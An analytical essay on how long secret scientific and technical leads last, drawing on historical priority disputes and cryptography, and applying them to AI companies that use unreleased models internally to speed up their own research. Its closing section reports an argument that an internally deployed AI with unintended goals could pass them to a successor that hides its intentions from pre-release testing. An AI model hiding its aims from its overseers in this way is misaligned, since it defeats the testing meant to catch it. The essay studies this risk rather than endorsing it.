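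Credit and policy played a larger part in OpenAI's release of the October manuscripts. Publication established its claim to hundreds of results. OpenAI was also facing criticism over Navier–Stokes and had consulted an advisory group on mathematics and AI at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the group had urged AI companies to publish mathematical results promptly and not to use them for marketing.

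Alpöge kept his result private for less than a week. He said it came together late on Sunday 15 November, when he messaged Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to ask whether he could announce it. Anthropic's shares began trading that Thursday, and he published on Friday. He wrote that there had been "a constraint to respect" and that he could not bear to wait any longer. OpenAI had beaten him to Navier–Stokes two months earlier and had just published progress towards the Riemann hypothesis, so he had good reason to hurry, whether or not he was thinking about rivals.

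### What the law requires

California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, imposes the clearest legal duty to report on unreleased models. Buck describes it as requiring companies to report every three months to the state's Office of Emergency Services on the risks from models they use internally. The largest developers must submit a summary of their own assessments of catastrophic risk, though they can set a different schedule if it is reasonable. Companies don't have to tell the public that a particular unreleased model exists or how good it is.

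American securities law may discourage a company from saying more. Zvi called on Anthropic to publish scores like Pachocki's, but also explained why it might not. The company had to be careful about public statements during the quiet period after its share sale, which lasted until 14 December. If it published an important figure then that it had left out of its prospectus, investors could sue over not having seen it before they bought the shares.

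## How long secret leads last when only revealed ones can be counted

The waits for unreleased AI models are only lower limits, but older secrets have fuller dates:

| Result | Discovery gap | Secret period | What ended the secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huygens, Saturn's moon | Unknown | 1 year | Huygens published |
| Newton, calculus | 9–10 years | 18–19 years | Leibniz published |
| Hooke, law of springs | Unknown | At least 2 years | Hooke published |
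| Scheele, oxygen | 2–3 years | 3–4 years | Priestley published |
| Cavendish, electric force | About 13 years | About 13 years | Coulomb published |
| Gauss, elliptic functions | 27–30 years | 27–30 years | Abel and Jacobi published |
| Gauss, least squares | 1–3 years | 1–3 years | Legendre published |
| Gauss, non-Euclidean geometry | 4–7 years | 10–13 years | Lobachevsky published |
| Darwin, natural selection | 19 years | Nearly 20 years | Wallace's essay led to a joint publication |
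| Breuer, hysteria | 7–11 years | 7–11 years | Janet published |
| Doeblin, random motion | About 2 years | About 2 years | Itô published |
| Wiles, counting method | Unknown | About 4 years | Wiles lectured on it |
| OpenAI, reasoning method | Unknown | More than 4 months | DeepSeek published |

The nine known gaps average about ten years, using the midpoint of each range. Where nobody knows when the rival made his discovery, the gap is measured to the date he published, so it may be slightly too long. The average is not a reliable estimate of the lead a discoverer can expect by keeping quiet.

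### The missing cases

Historians know these nine gaps because a rival turned up and somebody could later show that the first discoverer had been ahead. A case that fails either condition never gets a figure in the second column. Statisticians call this omission truncation, and it leaves nothing to count. They call a case censored if they know it exists but not how long it will last, as with OpenAI's unreleased mathematics model. A censored case is still useful because it has lasted at least until now.

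The count leaves out secrets that nobody has revealed. These probably include some of the longest, so the average lead comes out too short. Early publication also shortens the average, because it hides how far behind the rivals were. If Darwin had published his essay in 1844, nobody would know that Wallace was nineteen years behind him. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes Merton as saying that discoveries made only once are "the residual cases", and that all discoveries are in principle multiples. If he was right, almost every promptly published result had a lead over rivals that no one can measure.

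The average length of the known secret leads is too high because long leads are more likely to become famous. Writers retell the stories of Darwin and Gauss because the silence was long and the ending was painful. A chemist who found a compound four months before a rival, and didn't mind when the rival published, is unlikely to be written about.

First discoverers who left no dated papers are also missing from the count, which could bias the average lead in either direction. Papers have more time to disappear during a long silence, which removes long leads, but short leads need more precise dates to prove. Scheele's notes could be wrong by a year and still put him ahead of Priestley, whereas someone who was three weeks ahead needs a date accurate to within days.

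### Secrets that have not come out yet

Even a perfect archive of revealed secrets would give the wrong average if many secrets were recent. Suppose secrets last 20 years on average, and each is equally likely to come out in any year, however old it is. Their lengths then follow an exponential distribution, and the share still secret after t years is

e^(−t/20)

Suppose 1,000 secrets began ten years ago. About 607 of them, a share of e^(−0.5), are still secret, and the other 393 have come out. How long did those 393 stay secret?

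On average, one secret comes out for every 20 years of secrecy, so 393 revealed secrets imply a total of 393 × 20, or 7,860, years of secrecy across the whole group. The 607 secrets still kept account for 6,070 of those years, at ten years each. That leaves about 1,800 years for the 393 revealed secrets, an average of about 4.6 years each.

A historian who averaged only the revealed secrets would therefore underestimate how long secrets last by a factor of more than four. The error shrinks as the secrets age. If all 1,000 had begun forty years ago, those revealed by now would have lasted 13.7 years on average. The problem is therefore mild for secrets from Newton's century but severe for those of AI companies, which are only a few years old.

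### Owners who publish before a rival arrives

Voluntary publication distorts the average lead even when every secret has ended. Suppose rivals arrive at a rate of 0.1 a year, so a discoverer who never published would wait ten years on average for one. If discoverers also publish at a rate of 0.2 a year, secrets end at a combined rate of 0.3 a year and last 3.3 years on average (1/0.3). Out of 300 secrets, rivals end about 100 and discoverers end the rest.

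The 100 forced disclosures also come after 3.3 years on average, although a rival alone would take an average of ten. In 95 cases out of 100, a rival who needs fifteen years will find the result already in print and won't be counted as an independent discoverer, so historians see mostly the quick rivals.

The correct estimate uses all the secrets:

rate at which rivals arrive = forced disclosures ÷ total years of secrecy observed

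The 300 secrets lasted a total of 1,000 years, and dividing 100 by 1,000 gives the correct rate, 0.1 a year. The total includes years from secrets that their owners published and from secrets still being kept, because a rival could have arrived in any of those years but did not. In the earlier example, 393 endings divided by 7,870 years gives 0.05 a year, or one ending per 20 years of secrecy.

Applied to the historical cases, without OpenAI's, the formula gives nine rivals in about 98 years of secrecy, or one every eleven years. That is barely better than the plain average. In only three of those cases did the owner publish before any rival arrived, and science has had many other such secrets that nobody thought worth recording. The formula needs a sample of secrets chosen by someone who didn't know how they would end.

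It also assumes that rivals are equally likely to arrive in any year. Merton's account of discovery suggests that they become more likely over time, as the necessary knowledge accumulates. And it assumes that the threat of a rival doesn't prompt owners to publish. Lyell warned Darwin in 1856 that someone would get ahead of him. If Darwin had responded with a short paper, his case would have been recorded as eighteen years without a rival, even though Wallace was less than two years away. If owners often act on such warnings, rivals look rarer than they are.

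### More than one rival

If one rival arrives at a rate of r a year, the chance that he has not arrived after t years is e^(−rt). For n rivals who work independently at the same rate, the chance that none of them has arrived is

(e^(−rt))ⁿ = e^(−nrt)

The expected wait for the first of them is therefore 1/(nr), which is one nth of the wait for a single rival. If each would take 30 years alone, the waits are:

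| Independent rivals | Expected wait for the first |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30 years |
| 3 | 10 years |
| 10 | 3 years |
| 30 | 1 year |

A gap of ten years could mean one rival who would take ten years on average to make the same discovery, or thirty rivals who would each take three hundred. This makes it hard to apply a figure from one field to another.

Rivals are often not independent. Suppose the discovery requires an instrument that will not exist for another eight years. Thirty rivals would then take about nine years instead of one, and adding more could not bring that below eight. Rivals can also share a belief that the problem is hopeless, as most experts did about the conjecture behind Fermat's Last Theorem. One may give up after hearing that another is ahead, as James Gregory did when he learned of Newton's work on series. A public demonstration can instead prompt many rivals to start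 work at once, as o1-preview probably did.

### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

Two secrets in cryptography provide a partial check on the historical cases, because their owners stayed silent even after rivals had published and did not disclose them until years later.

Until about 1970, cryptographers assumed that two people had to share a secret key before they could exchange secret messages. Distributing keys was difficult for the armed forces, and James Ellis worked on this problem at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, Ellis recalls reading a wartime report from Bell Telephone about an unusual way to protect a call. The listener would add noise to the line and subtract it from what he received. An eavesdropper who did not know the noise would hear nothing useful, even though the two people had not agreed on a secret beforehand.

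Ellis realized that the same thing might be possible with written messages if the recipient took part in encrypting them. In January 1970 he proved that it was, using look-up tables too large for anyone to build. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in November 1973, and another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, found one in January 1974 and a simpler version later that year.

In an example of Williamson's simpler version with very small numbers, Anna and Ben openly agree to use powers of 2 and to keep only the remainder after dividing by 13.

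1. Anna secretly picks 4. She works out 2⁴ = 16, which leaves 3, and sends Ben the 3.
2. Ben secretly picks 5. He works out 2⁵ = 32, which leaves 6, and sends Anna the 6.
3. Anna raises Ben's 6 to the power 4 and gets 1,296, which leaves 9.
4. Ben raises Anna's 3 to the power 5 and gets 243, which also leaves 9.

They now share the number 9, which neither of them sent, and can use it as the key for an ordinary cipher. An eavesdropper who has seen 3 and 6 could find the secret powers by trial, but nobody knows a practical way to find them on an ordinary computer when the numbers are hundreds of digits long.

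The American cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea in 1976, and then the method above. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman followed in 1977 with RSA, which is essentially Cocks's method. Cocks (2008), in *The Growth and Development of Public Key Cryptography*, sets out both sequences:

| Idea | At GCHQ | In public | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a shared secret | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, January 1976 | 6 years |
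| Method now called RSA | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 | 3 years 4 months |
| Key exchange | Williamson, autumn 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | About 2 years |

The last gap is less certain than the others. Williamson did not write up his simpler method until August 1976, so its 1974 date depends on later recollection, and the dated report came only three months before Diffie and Hellman's paper. But he had already written up the related method in January 1974. Bomgardner's *Non-Secret Encryption*, a history for the American National Security Agency (NSA), quotes an internal memorandum of October 1976 that refers to a top-secret 1974 paper by Williamson and concludes that the idea was "a 'SECRET' no longer".

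Ellis also misjudged how much of the lead was left. In July 1976 he wrote in a classified paper that Diffie and Hellman had little idea how to make their scheme practical. According to Bomgardner, they found a way about a month later.

GCHQ did not disclose its work until December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died. It had kept the work secret for nearly 28 years, much longer than its lead, which lasted between two and six years.

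This check does not remove the selection effect. Ellis wrote that cryptographers normally reveal a secret only when keeping it can bring no further benefit, and that he would describe only techniques that were already public. GCHQ could therefore speak about this secret because outsiders had found it. If GCHQ has other secrets that no outsider has found, they are presumably still in its files, and their gaps are longer.

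### Differential cryptanalysis at IBM

In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM to protect the messages between its cash machines and its central computer. IBM's solution became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977. The designers knew of a powerful way to attack ciphers and strengthened DES against it. In *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994), Coppersmith, one of the designers, describes what the team knew by 1974.

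The attack, differential cryptanalysis, compares two messages that differ in a known way. DES repeatedly combines message bits with key bits by a rule that gives 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they match. Suppose two messages contain 1011 and 1001, and the unknown key bits are 0110. Combining each with the key gives 1101 and 1111. These differ only in the third bit, as the original bits did, so the key does not affect the difference.

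DES next sends the bits through substitution tables, which are meant to scramble them. If a certain difference between two inputs to a table often produces one particular difference between their outputs, an attacker can follow a probable pattern through the cipher and work out the key from it. IBM's designers required that, for any given input difference, no more than 8 of the 32 possible pairs should give the same output difference. As a result, an attacker would need the target machine to encrypt more than 100 trillion chosen messages.

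IBM talked to the NSA and kept its design rules for DES secret, because publishing them would have revealed differential cryptanalysis. Many outsiders suspected that DES contained a hidden weakness. Biham and Shamir, who had worked on the attack since 1988, published it independently in *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* (1990). Sean Murphy had published the method earlier that year. IBM's lead was 14 years if counted to 1988, or 16 if counted to 1990. Coppersmith told Biham and Shamir that IBM had known of the attack shortly before their book on the subject went to press, and he published the design rules in 1994.

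Coppersmith had an interest in defending DES, but the tables support his account. They had been in print since the 1970s, and anyone could check that they met the rules he described.

The rediscovery also shows that rivals can be far from independent. After 14 years without a public sign of the attack, several researchers found all or part of it within about two years, and they had all worked on FEAL, a weak new cipher from the Japanese company NTT. Bert den Boer used some of the ideas against it in 1988, and Murphy was attacking a later version. In *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, Biham and Shamir write that FEAL also prompted the first version of their own attack.

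### Secret software flaws

Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, got access to a collection of about 200 zero-day vulnerabilities, software flaws that the software's maker does not know about. Threatpost reports that about 40% of them were still undisclosed. Historians almost never have data on secrets that are still being kept. The study could therefore include those flaws as censored cases, whose full lifespans are not yet known, instead of leaving them out.

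According to the slides for Black Hat's *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017), the flaws had an average life expectancy of 6.9 years after discovery. The Intercept (2017) reports that a quarter lasted less than 18 months and a quarter lasted a decade or more. In an exponential distribution with the same average, a quarter would end within two years and a quarter would last at least 9.6 years, so a constant rate fits these secrets fairly well. Severe flaws did not come out sooner than minor ones.

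RAND also estimated that outsiders found about 5.7% of the flaws each year. If that rate held steady, outsiders would take about 17 years on average to find a given flaw, much longer than 6.9 years. Software upgrades made some flaws useless before anyone else found them, which may explain part of the difference. According to the slides, the rate of rediscovery also depends heavily on how long a period it is measured over.

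Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that the collection is small and may be unusual. RAND could also see only flaws that became public. If a foreign intelligence agency had found one and kept it secret, the flaw would still have looked safe even though the lead was over. Gauss would have been in the same position if Schweikart had never sent him the note on geometry.

### How fast industrial secrets leak

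Companies lose many leads through leaks rather than independent discovery by rivals. The economist Edwin Mansfield collected data from 100 American firms for *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985) and found that rivals generally knew of a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months. Once the firm had developed it, details of its nature and operation generally leaked out within about a year.

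These leads are much shorter than the historical ones, and the survey may be a better guide to ordinary secrets because Mansfield did not pick its cases for their fame. But a firm may not know what its rivals have learned, so some leaks could have happened sooner than it thought. Mansfield measured how long information stayed private, and the commercial advantage can last much longer because a rival who knows how a process works may still need years to build a factory that uses it.

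Published knowledge can take longer than that to have a visible effect. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?*, a later study, measured how long American firms and universities took to cite scientific work. The most common delay between firms averaged 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. This is consistent with Mansfield, because engineers can learn of a rival's process in a year and cite it several years later, or never.

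### Races to publish protein structures

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Journals require them to deposit each structure in the Protein Data Bank, a public database, before publication. The database keeps each deposit hidden until the paper comes out, usually two to six months later. If no paper appears, it releases the structure after a year. The records therefore show when each team finished, including many teams that lost a race and never published.

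Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, used these records to find races between 1999 and 2017. They counted a race when two teams had independently deposited structures of the same or a very similar protein before either deposit became public, and they treated the team whose structure came out first as the winner. They found 1,611 races involving 3,279 projects, about 5% of the 67,297 projects in the period.

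One race concerned an enzyme bound to the protein that supplies it with electrons:

| | University of California, Irvine | Leiden University |
|---|---|---|
| Collected the data | 14 September 2012 | 3 February 2012 |
| Deposited the structure | 27 March 2013 | 3 April 2013 |
| Structure became public | 19 June 2013 | 21 August 2013 |

Leiden collected its data more than seven months before Irvine but finished a week after Irvine did. If the date of deposit counts as the date of discovery, Irvine's private lead was seven days. No historian could reconstruct a gap that short from notebooks and memories, and neither team probably knew about it at the time.

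The data also allow a rough estimate of how often rivals arrive. If projects stayed hidden for four months on average, the 67,297 projects add up to about 22,400 years of secrecy. A rival's structure came out first in 1,668 cases, or about once every 13 years of secrecy. If the average was two months, the estimate falls to about 7 years, and if it was six months, it rises to about 20.

Rivals probably reach new structures faster than these figures suggest. Many of the projects followed up on proteins whose structures were already public, so nobody could beat them to a first publication. Hill and Stein also left out races that ended less than two weeks apart, along with some very complex proteins. The average combines proteins that several laboratories wanted with others that interested almost nobody. Each secret lasted only months, so the data can't show what would happen to a team that stayed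 silent for ten years.

Teams that lost before they had finished are harder to study. Hill and Stein looked separately at teams that had collected data but not yet deposited a structure when a rival's came out. These teams took 1.4 years longer to deposit a structure after collecting data than teams that lost after depositing. Many used the rival's structure to help solve their own, or added new analysis to make their paper worth publishing. Nobody can tell when they would have finished without the rival's paper, so the discovery gap can't be measured.

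Structural biology is also unusual. The question of a protein's structure has one right answer, which makes it easy to tell when two teams have found the same thing. Most researchers in the field don't share results before publication, so rivals often have no warning.

Hill and Stein asked structural biologists how likely a rival was to publish first once a paper had gone to a journal. The average answer was 27%, but the rate in the records was about 3%. The biologists also expected the losing paper to get 59% fewer citations than the winner, when the actual penalty was 21%. Only 822 of the 8,984 people who received the survey replied, and scientists who had lost a race may have been more likely to reply. Even so, the large difference suggests that many scientists expect rivals to publish sooner than they do.

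## Using a discovery in private and publishing it

A structural biologist who has finished a protein structure and written the paper gains little by hiding it any longer. A company that has finished an AI model can put it to work the same day and tell nobody. This difference is the main reason to think that leads in AI might outlast leads in science. The argument has five steps:

1. Scientists mainly gain credit from a theory, and they have to publish to get it.
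2. A model can do valuable work, such as writing software or planning experiments, while outsiders don't know it exists.
3. Its owner therefore has less reason to disclose it.
4. A rival who finds the same theory can take the credit for it, but a rival with an equally good model can't stop the first owner from using his.
5. If the model's work is AI research, it helps to build its own successor, so using it may lengthen the lead.

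People used secret discoveries long before computers. Two of the best-known cases are a method for solving equations and a surgical instrument.

### The solution of the cubic

In about 1515 Scipione del Ferro, a professor at Bologna, found how to solve one type of cubic equation, written today as x³ + px = q. The procedure for x³ + 6x = 20 is:

1. Find two numbers that differ by 20 and whose product is the cube of a third of 6, which is 8. They are √108 + 10 and √108 − 10, or about 20.392 and 0.392.
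2. Take their cube roots, which are about 2.732 and 0.732.
3. Subtract the smaller from the larger. The answer is 2, and 2³ + 6 × 2 is indeed 20.

To see why it works, call the two cube roots a and b. Ordinary algebra gives

(a − b)³ = a³ − b³ − 3ab(a − b)

Here a³ − b³ is 20 and ab is 2, so if x is a − b, then x³ = 20 − 6x.

Del Ferro never published his method. Italian mathematicians of his time challenged each other to public contests in which each man set problems for the other. Pupils, money and sometimes a teaching post depended on the result. A secret method was ideal for these contests because its owner could set problems that only he could solve. He could also win without revealing the method, since anyone could check his answers by putting them back into the equation.

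Before he died in 1526, del Ferro taught the method to a pupil, Antonio Maria Fior. In 1535 Fior challenged Niccolò Tartaglia, a teacher of mathematics in Venice, and set him thirty problems that all needed del Ferro's method. By his own account, Tartaglia had heard that Fior had learned a secret from a great mathematician. He worked hard to find the method, succeeded shortly before the deadline, and solved all thirty problems in a few hours. Fior did badly on the problems Tartaglia had set him.

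Del Ferro's method had been private for about twenty years when Fior tried to profit from it and lost his lead. Tartaglia heard the rumour that Fior could solve cubics, so he knew there was a solution to find. Once he found it, the secret was useless to Fior, because a method can win a contest only if the opponent lacks it. The fourth step of the argument fails here, since the rival's arrival ended the private use as well as any claim to credit.

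Tartaglia kept the method secret too. In 1539 he told it to Girolamo Cardano, a physician and mathematician in Milan, who, according to Tartaglia, swore never to publish it. Cardano's pupil Lodovico Ferrari then used it to solve equations containing the fourth power of the unknown, but neither man could publish that result without revealing Tartaglia's method. In 1543 they went to Bologna, where del Ferro's son-in-law showed them del Ferro's notebook. Cardano decided that his promise did not cover del Ferro's discovery. He published the method in *Ars Magna* (1545) and credited both del Ferro and Tartaglia, but mathematicians still call it Cardano's formula.

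### The Chamberlen forceps

The Chamberlens, a family of Huguenot surgeons in London, kept the obstetric forceps to themselves for about a century. The operator slides the two curved blades in one at a time, on either side of the baby's head, then locks them together and pulls. Without forceps, a surgeon who could not free the head often had to remove the child with hooks to save the mother.

The inventor of the obstetric forceps was probably one of two brothers, both named Peter Chamberlen, who died in 1626 and 1631. They left no dated record of the invention. Later writers said the family carried the forceps in a large carved box, sent everyone else out of the room and blindfolded the mother. Some of these details may be legend, but the family did keep the forceps secret. In 1670 Hugh Chamberlen, a grandson of the younger Peter, tried to sell the secret in Paris. The obstetrician François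 Mauriceau tested him on a woman with a badly deformed pelvis. Chamberlen worked for hours but could not deliver the baby. The woman died, and nobody bought the secret.

Two years later Hugh Chamberlen published an English translation of Mauriceau's textbook. He said in the preface that his family could deliver such children without hooks, and apologized for not explaining how. He wrote that his father and brothers practised the same art, and that he could not publish the method without injuring them. This is unusually direct evidence for the second and third steps of the argument. The family earned fees from the forceps while keeping them secret, and would have lost those fees by disclosing them.

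Chamberlen's announcement helped rivals far less than Fior's boast had helped Tartaglia. Jan Palfijn, a surgeon from Ghent, showed a similar instrument to the Paris Academy of Sciences in about 1720, almost fifty years after the preface, and English practitioners published descriptions in the 1730s. Some of them may have learned of it from the Chamberlens. If Palfijn found it independently, the family's lead lasted at least ninety years.

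Once other people had forceps, the Chamberlens' own pair would have worked as well as before, but the family could not have charged as much for using it. Delivering babies with the forceps also did not help them invent a better instrument, so using it did not extend their lead. Mothers and children outside the practice suffered because of the secret, though nobody can say how many of them the forceps would have saved.

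### What Newton and Gauss gained from unpublished methods

Before Newton printed any of his calculus, it earned him credit with a few readers, and he could use it in his own research. Barrow knew *De analysi* when he gave up his Cambridge professorship in 1669, and Newton, aged twenty-six, succeeded him that autumn. During the quarrel with Leibniz, Newton claimed to have found most of the results in the *Principia* by fluxions and then rewritten them as geometry. Few of his surviving papers support this, and he had a motive to exaggerate.

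Gauss became famous for predicting where Ceres would reappear before he had published his method. Around 1805 he also found a shortcut for fitting a repeating curve to the positions of an asteroid. With twelve positions, the direct calculation takes about 12 × 12, or 144, multiplications. Splitting the twelve into groups of three and four reduces this to about 12 × (3 + 4), or 84. Gauss used the shortcut on the asteroid Pallas but never published it. His editors printed it in 1866, but almost nobody noticed until after 1965, when the American mathematicians James Cooley and John Tukey made the same idea famous as the fast Fourier transform.

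So scientists can benefit from a secret method too, and the contrast between theories and models is less sharp than the argument implies. They differ more in how much the owner can use them in secret. Gauss could apply his shortcut only as fast as he could calculate by hand, while OpenAI reportedly ran 10,000 copies of an unreleased model on a single problem.

### The arithmetic of a growing lead

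Suppose an unreleased model lets a company do research at s times the normal speed. In m months the company makes s × m months of normal progress, and a rival at normal speed makes m months of progress. The lead therefore grows by

(s − 1) × m

| Speed of research, s | Added in 6 months | Added in 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.6 months | 1.2 months |
| 1.3 | 1.8 months | 3.6 months |
| 1.5 | 3 months | 6 months |
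| 2 | 6 months | 12 months |

This assumes that rivals do not speed up. If a rival works at r times the normal speed, the lead grows by (s − r) × m. In six months, a company working at twice the normal speed gains three months on a rival working at 1.5 times the normal speed, and nothing on a rival that has also doubled its speed.

If everyone's research speeds up, leads get shorter in calendar time. At double speed, a rival can make up a lead of six months' normal research in three months.

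The formula also depends on the speed of the whole research process, which is harder to measure than the speed of any one part. By Amdahl's law, if writing code takes 60% of the time on a project and that time falls to zero, the other 40% remains, so the project is only 1/0.4, or 2.5, times as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic ran into this limit when Claude began to produce code faster than people could review it.

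### How much AI speeds up research at Anthropic

Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its AI research Claude carries out. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, explains how the company built it. Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories and subcategories. Claude then studied how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded how much of it was automated. In August, Claude "led" 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February. Leading meant doing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude did none of the work entirely on its own.

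The index relies on Claude's grades of Claude's work, and it doesn't give a value for s. A company could hand a quarter of its tasks to AI and barely speed up if those tasks weren't holding up the rest.

The amount of code is another indirect measure. Anthropic said that its staff added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate the effect on research. All of his models imply that a researcher's output more than doubled, if the new code is as good as the old and no wordier. He notes that some of his colleagues disagree, and the condition about code quality is a large one.

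The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. They compared how fast the company's models had improved since October 2025 with how fast they had improved in the year and a half before that. Their best estimate and the others published that autumn are:

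| Source of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's report on Opus 5.5, September 2026 | At least 1.5 |
| Anthropic's report on Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| METR, with Anthropic's unreleased models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, with other ways of analysing the test scores | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, with other laboratories' models included | 1.4 |

Lorica (2026) gives the last two rows in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* and points out that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. For a team working at 1.9 times its old speed, six months of work would add 5.4 months to its lead over a rival still at the old speed. At 1.1 times, it would add about 18 days.

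METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, and was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused it. Eighty per cent of 0.9 is 0.72, so AI alone would give an s of about 1.7, or 4.3 extra months in half a year. But the staff also used released models, which rivals could buy, so even this figure overestimates what Anthropic gained from secrecy.

Employees reported much larger effects. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, users of the best internal model said it made them about twelve times as productive on average. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people had answered with little thought and one person's speed is not the same as the company's. METR also warned that progress before October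 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change.

Outsiders could hardly have found the acceleration themselves. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi notes that the released models alone are consistent with one jump and an otherwise steady pace. The steeper trend is clear only with the three models that Anthropic had finished between July and October but not released.

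Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it "could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, defended this in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He said the causes of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could serve others as a roadmap. The motive is reasonable, but readers have to take METR's judgement on trust, and Anthropic hid the evidence partly to protect the lead that the evidence describes.

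Anthropic has set a threshold for taking extra precautions, which it reaches when AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that in August the company did not believe its models had reached it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the models of mid-July already had. On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, and that a day earlier it had said its newest released model probably fell short. A sustained doubling of the pace of research is therefore a serious possibility that nobody has yet demonstrated.

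### Whether the speed-up feeds on itself

The formula for a growing lead treats s as fixed, but s will rise if a faster laboratory builds a better model that makes the laboratory faster still. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) worked out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* how strong this loop must be to keep accelerating without more staff or computing power.

They measured ability with Epoch AI's index of test results. They estimate that the loop sustains itself if each extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive, and that the actual figure has been about 9% since the launch of AI coding agents.

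On the figures they cite, a 1% improvement in the efficiency of training methods raises the index by about 0.065 points. If each point makes research 15% more productive, that improvement raises research productivity by about 1%. If this eventually brings another 1% improvement in efficiency, the process can sustain itself. At 9% a point, research becomes only about 0.6% more productive. The next round adds about 0.35%, then 0.2%, and the effect dies away. All the rounds together still turn the original 1% into about 2.4%.

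So a lead can grow even if the loop is too weak to sustain itself, as long as s is above the rival's speed. The 15% threshold matters for whether the lead keeps growing faster and faster.

Cunningham and colleagues call their calculation rough, and it relies on unreliable reports of how much AI helps engineers. They also think the 9% has been rising. In a note for METR (2026), two of them list shortages that might stop an acceleration, including those of data, computing power and time for experiments. They did not find overwhelming evidence for any of these and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

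### Why a company might release its best model anyway

AI companies need revenue, and they earn most of it from models that customers can use. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and points out that more revenue buys more computing power. A company that hid its best model could therefore fall behind because it couldn't afford enough computing power. The Chamberlens did not face this problem, because they could charge for delivering babies without handing over the forceps.

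But a company can sell one model and keep a better one. Cunningham and colleagues also note that investors finance much of the industry's spending because they expect future returns, so a laboratory can pay for computers before it earns the money. The need for revenue limits how far a company's public model can fall behind its competitors' models, but it doesn't force the company to release everything it has, especially if competitors are holding models back too.

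Those competitors use their own unreleased models for research. A Google manager said in September that the company was seeing early signs of AI improving itself, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The same article cites Amodei's estimate that the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. If they all speed up by similar amounts, using the models in secret doesn't lengthen any laboratory's lead over the others. But it could lengthen their lead over companies with weaker models. Amodei puts their lead over Chinese developers at six to twelve months. METR studied only Anthropic, so nobody outside the companies can compare their speeds.

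Staff and ideas also move between companies, and Buck thinks few of their technical secrets last. One of his examples is a rule for dividing computing power between a larger model and more training text. Google DeepMind published it in 2022, but by his account people at OpenAI and Anthropic already knew it. All three could use the rule privately, so it gave none of them an advantage over the others.

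Leaks may matter less if research speeds up. Mansfield found that details of new industrial technology generally leaked within about a year. If research moved twice as fast, a year-old secret would be as outdated as a two-year-old secret was at the old pace. A rival who learns how a model works also needs the computing power to train one. Theft is more serious, because a thief who copies the parameters gets the finished model. Acharya and Delaney describe unreleased models as an obvious target for foreign governments and rival companies.

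A company that publishes what its model has achieved tells rivals what is possible, as Fior did by boasting and OpenAI did with o1-preview. A company can avoid this by using the model only for its own research, but it then gives up credit that would help it attract investors and recruits. OpenAI evidently wanted that credit when it published hundreds of proofs by a model it had not released. Rivals can also know for decades that something exists and still not find it, as Hugh Chamberlen's preface shows.

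### The case against delaying public release

Many safety proposals would have companies withhold a model from the public until it passes safety tests. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that this can make things worse if the company keeps using the model internally. AI Futures wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which one company automates its own research.

The essay's argument depends on the order of events. A company first uses an AI internally to build a more capable one, and only later considers releasing the successor. If the first AI has goals its developers did not intend, it may pass them on. By the time anyone tests the successor for release, it may be able to hide its intentions, and the company will be under pressure from competitors and customers to release it. Delaying release therefore adds protection at this late step but not at the more important early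 one, when the first AI builds the successor. The delay also widens the gap between what insiders have and what everyone else has seen, which concentrates power in one company and gives governments less time to react.

The author accepts that a public release has drawbacks. He thinks the biggest is plausibly that rivals can use the model for their own research or distil it, which speeds up the whole field and shrinks the leader's advantage. Criminals can use it too, and he agrees that a delay probably helps against misuse in the short term. He still thinks the benefits of release are greater, though he is far from confident. In a footnote, he suggests that companies should release any model nearly able to automate AI research before using it for that purpose themselves.

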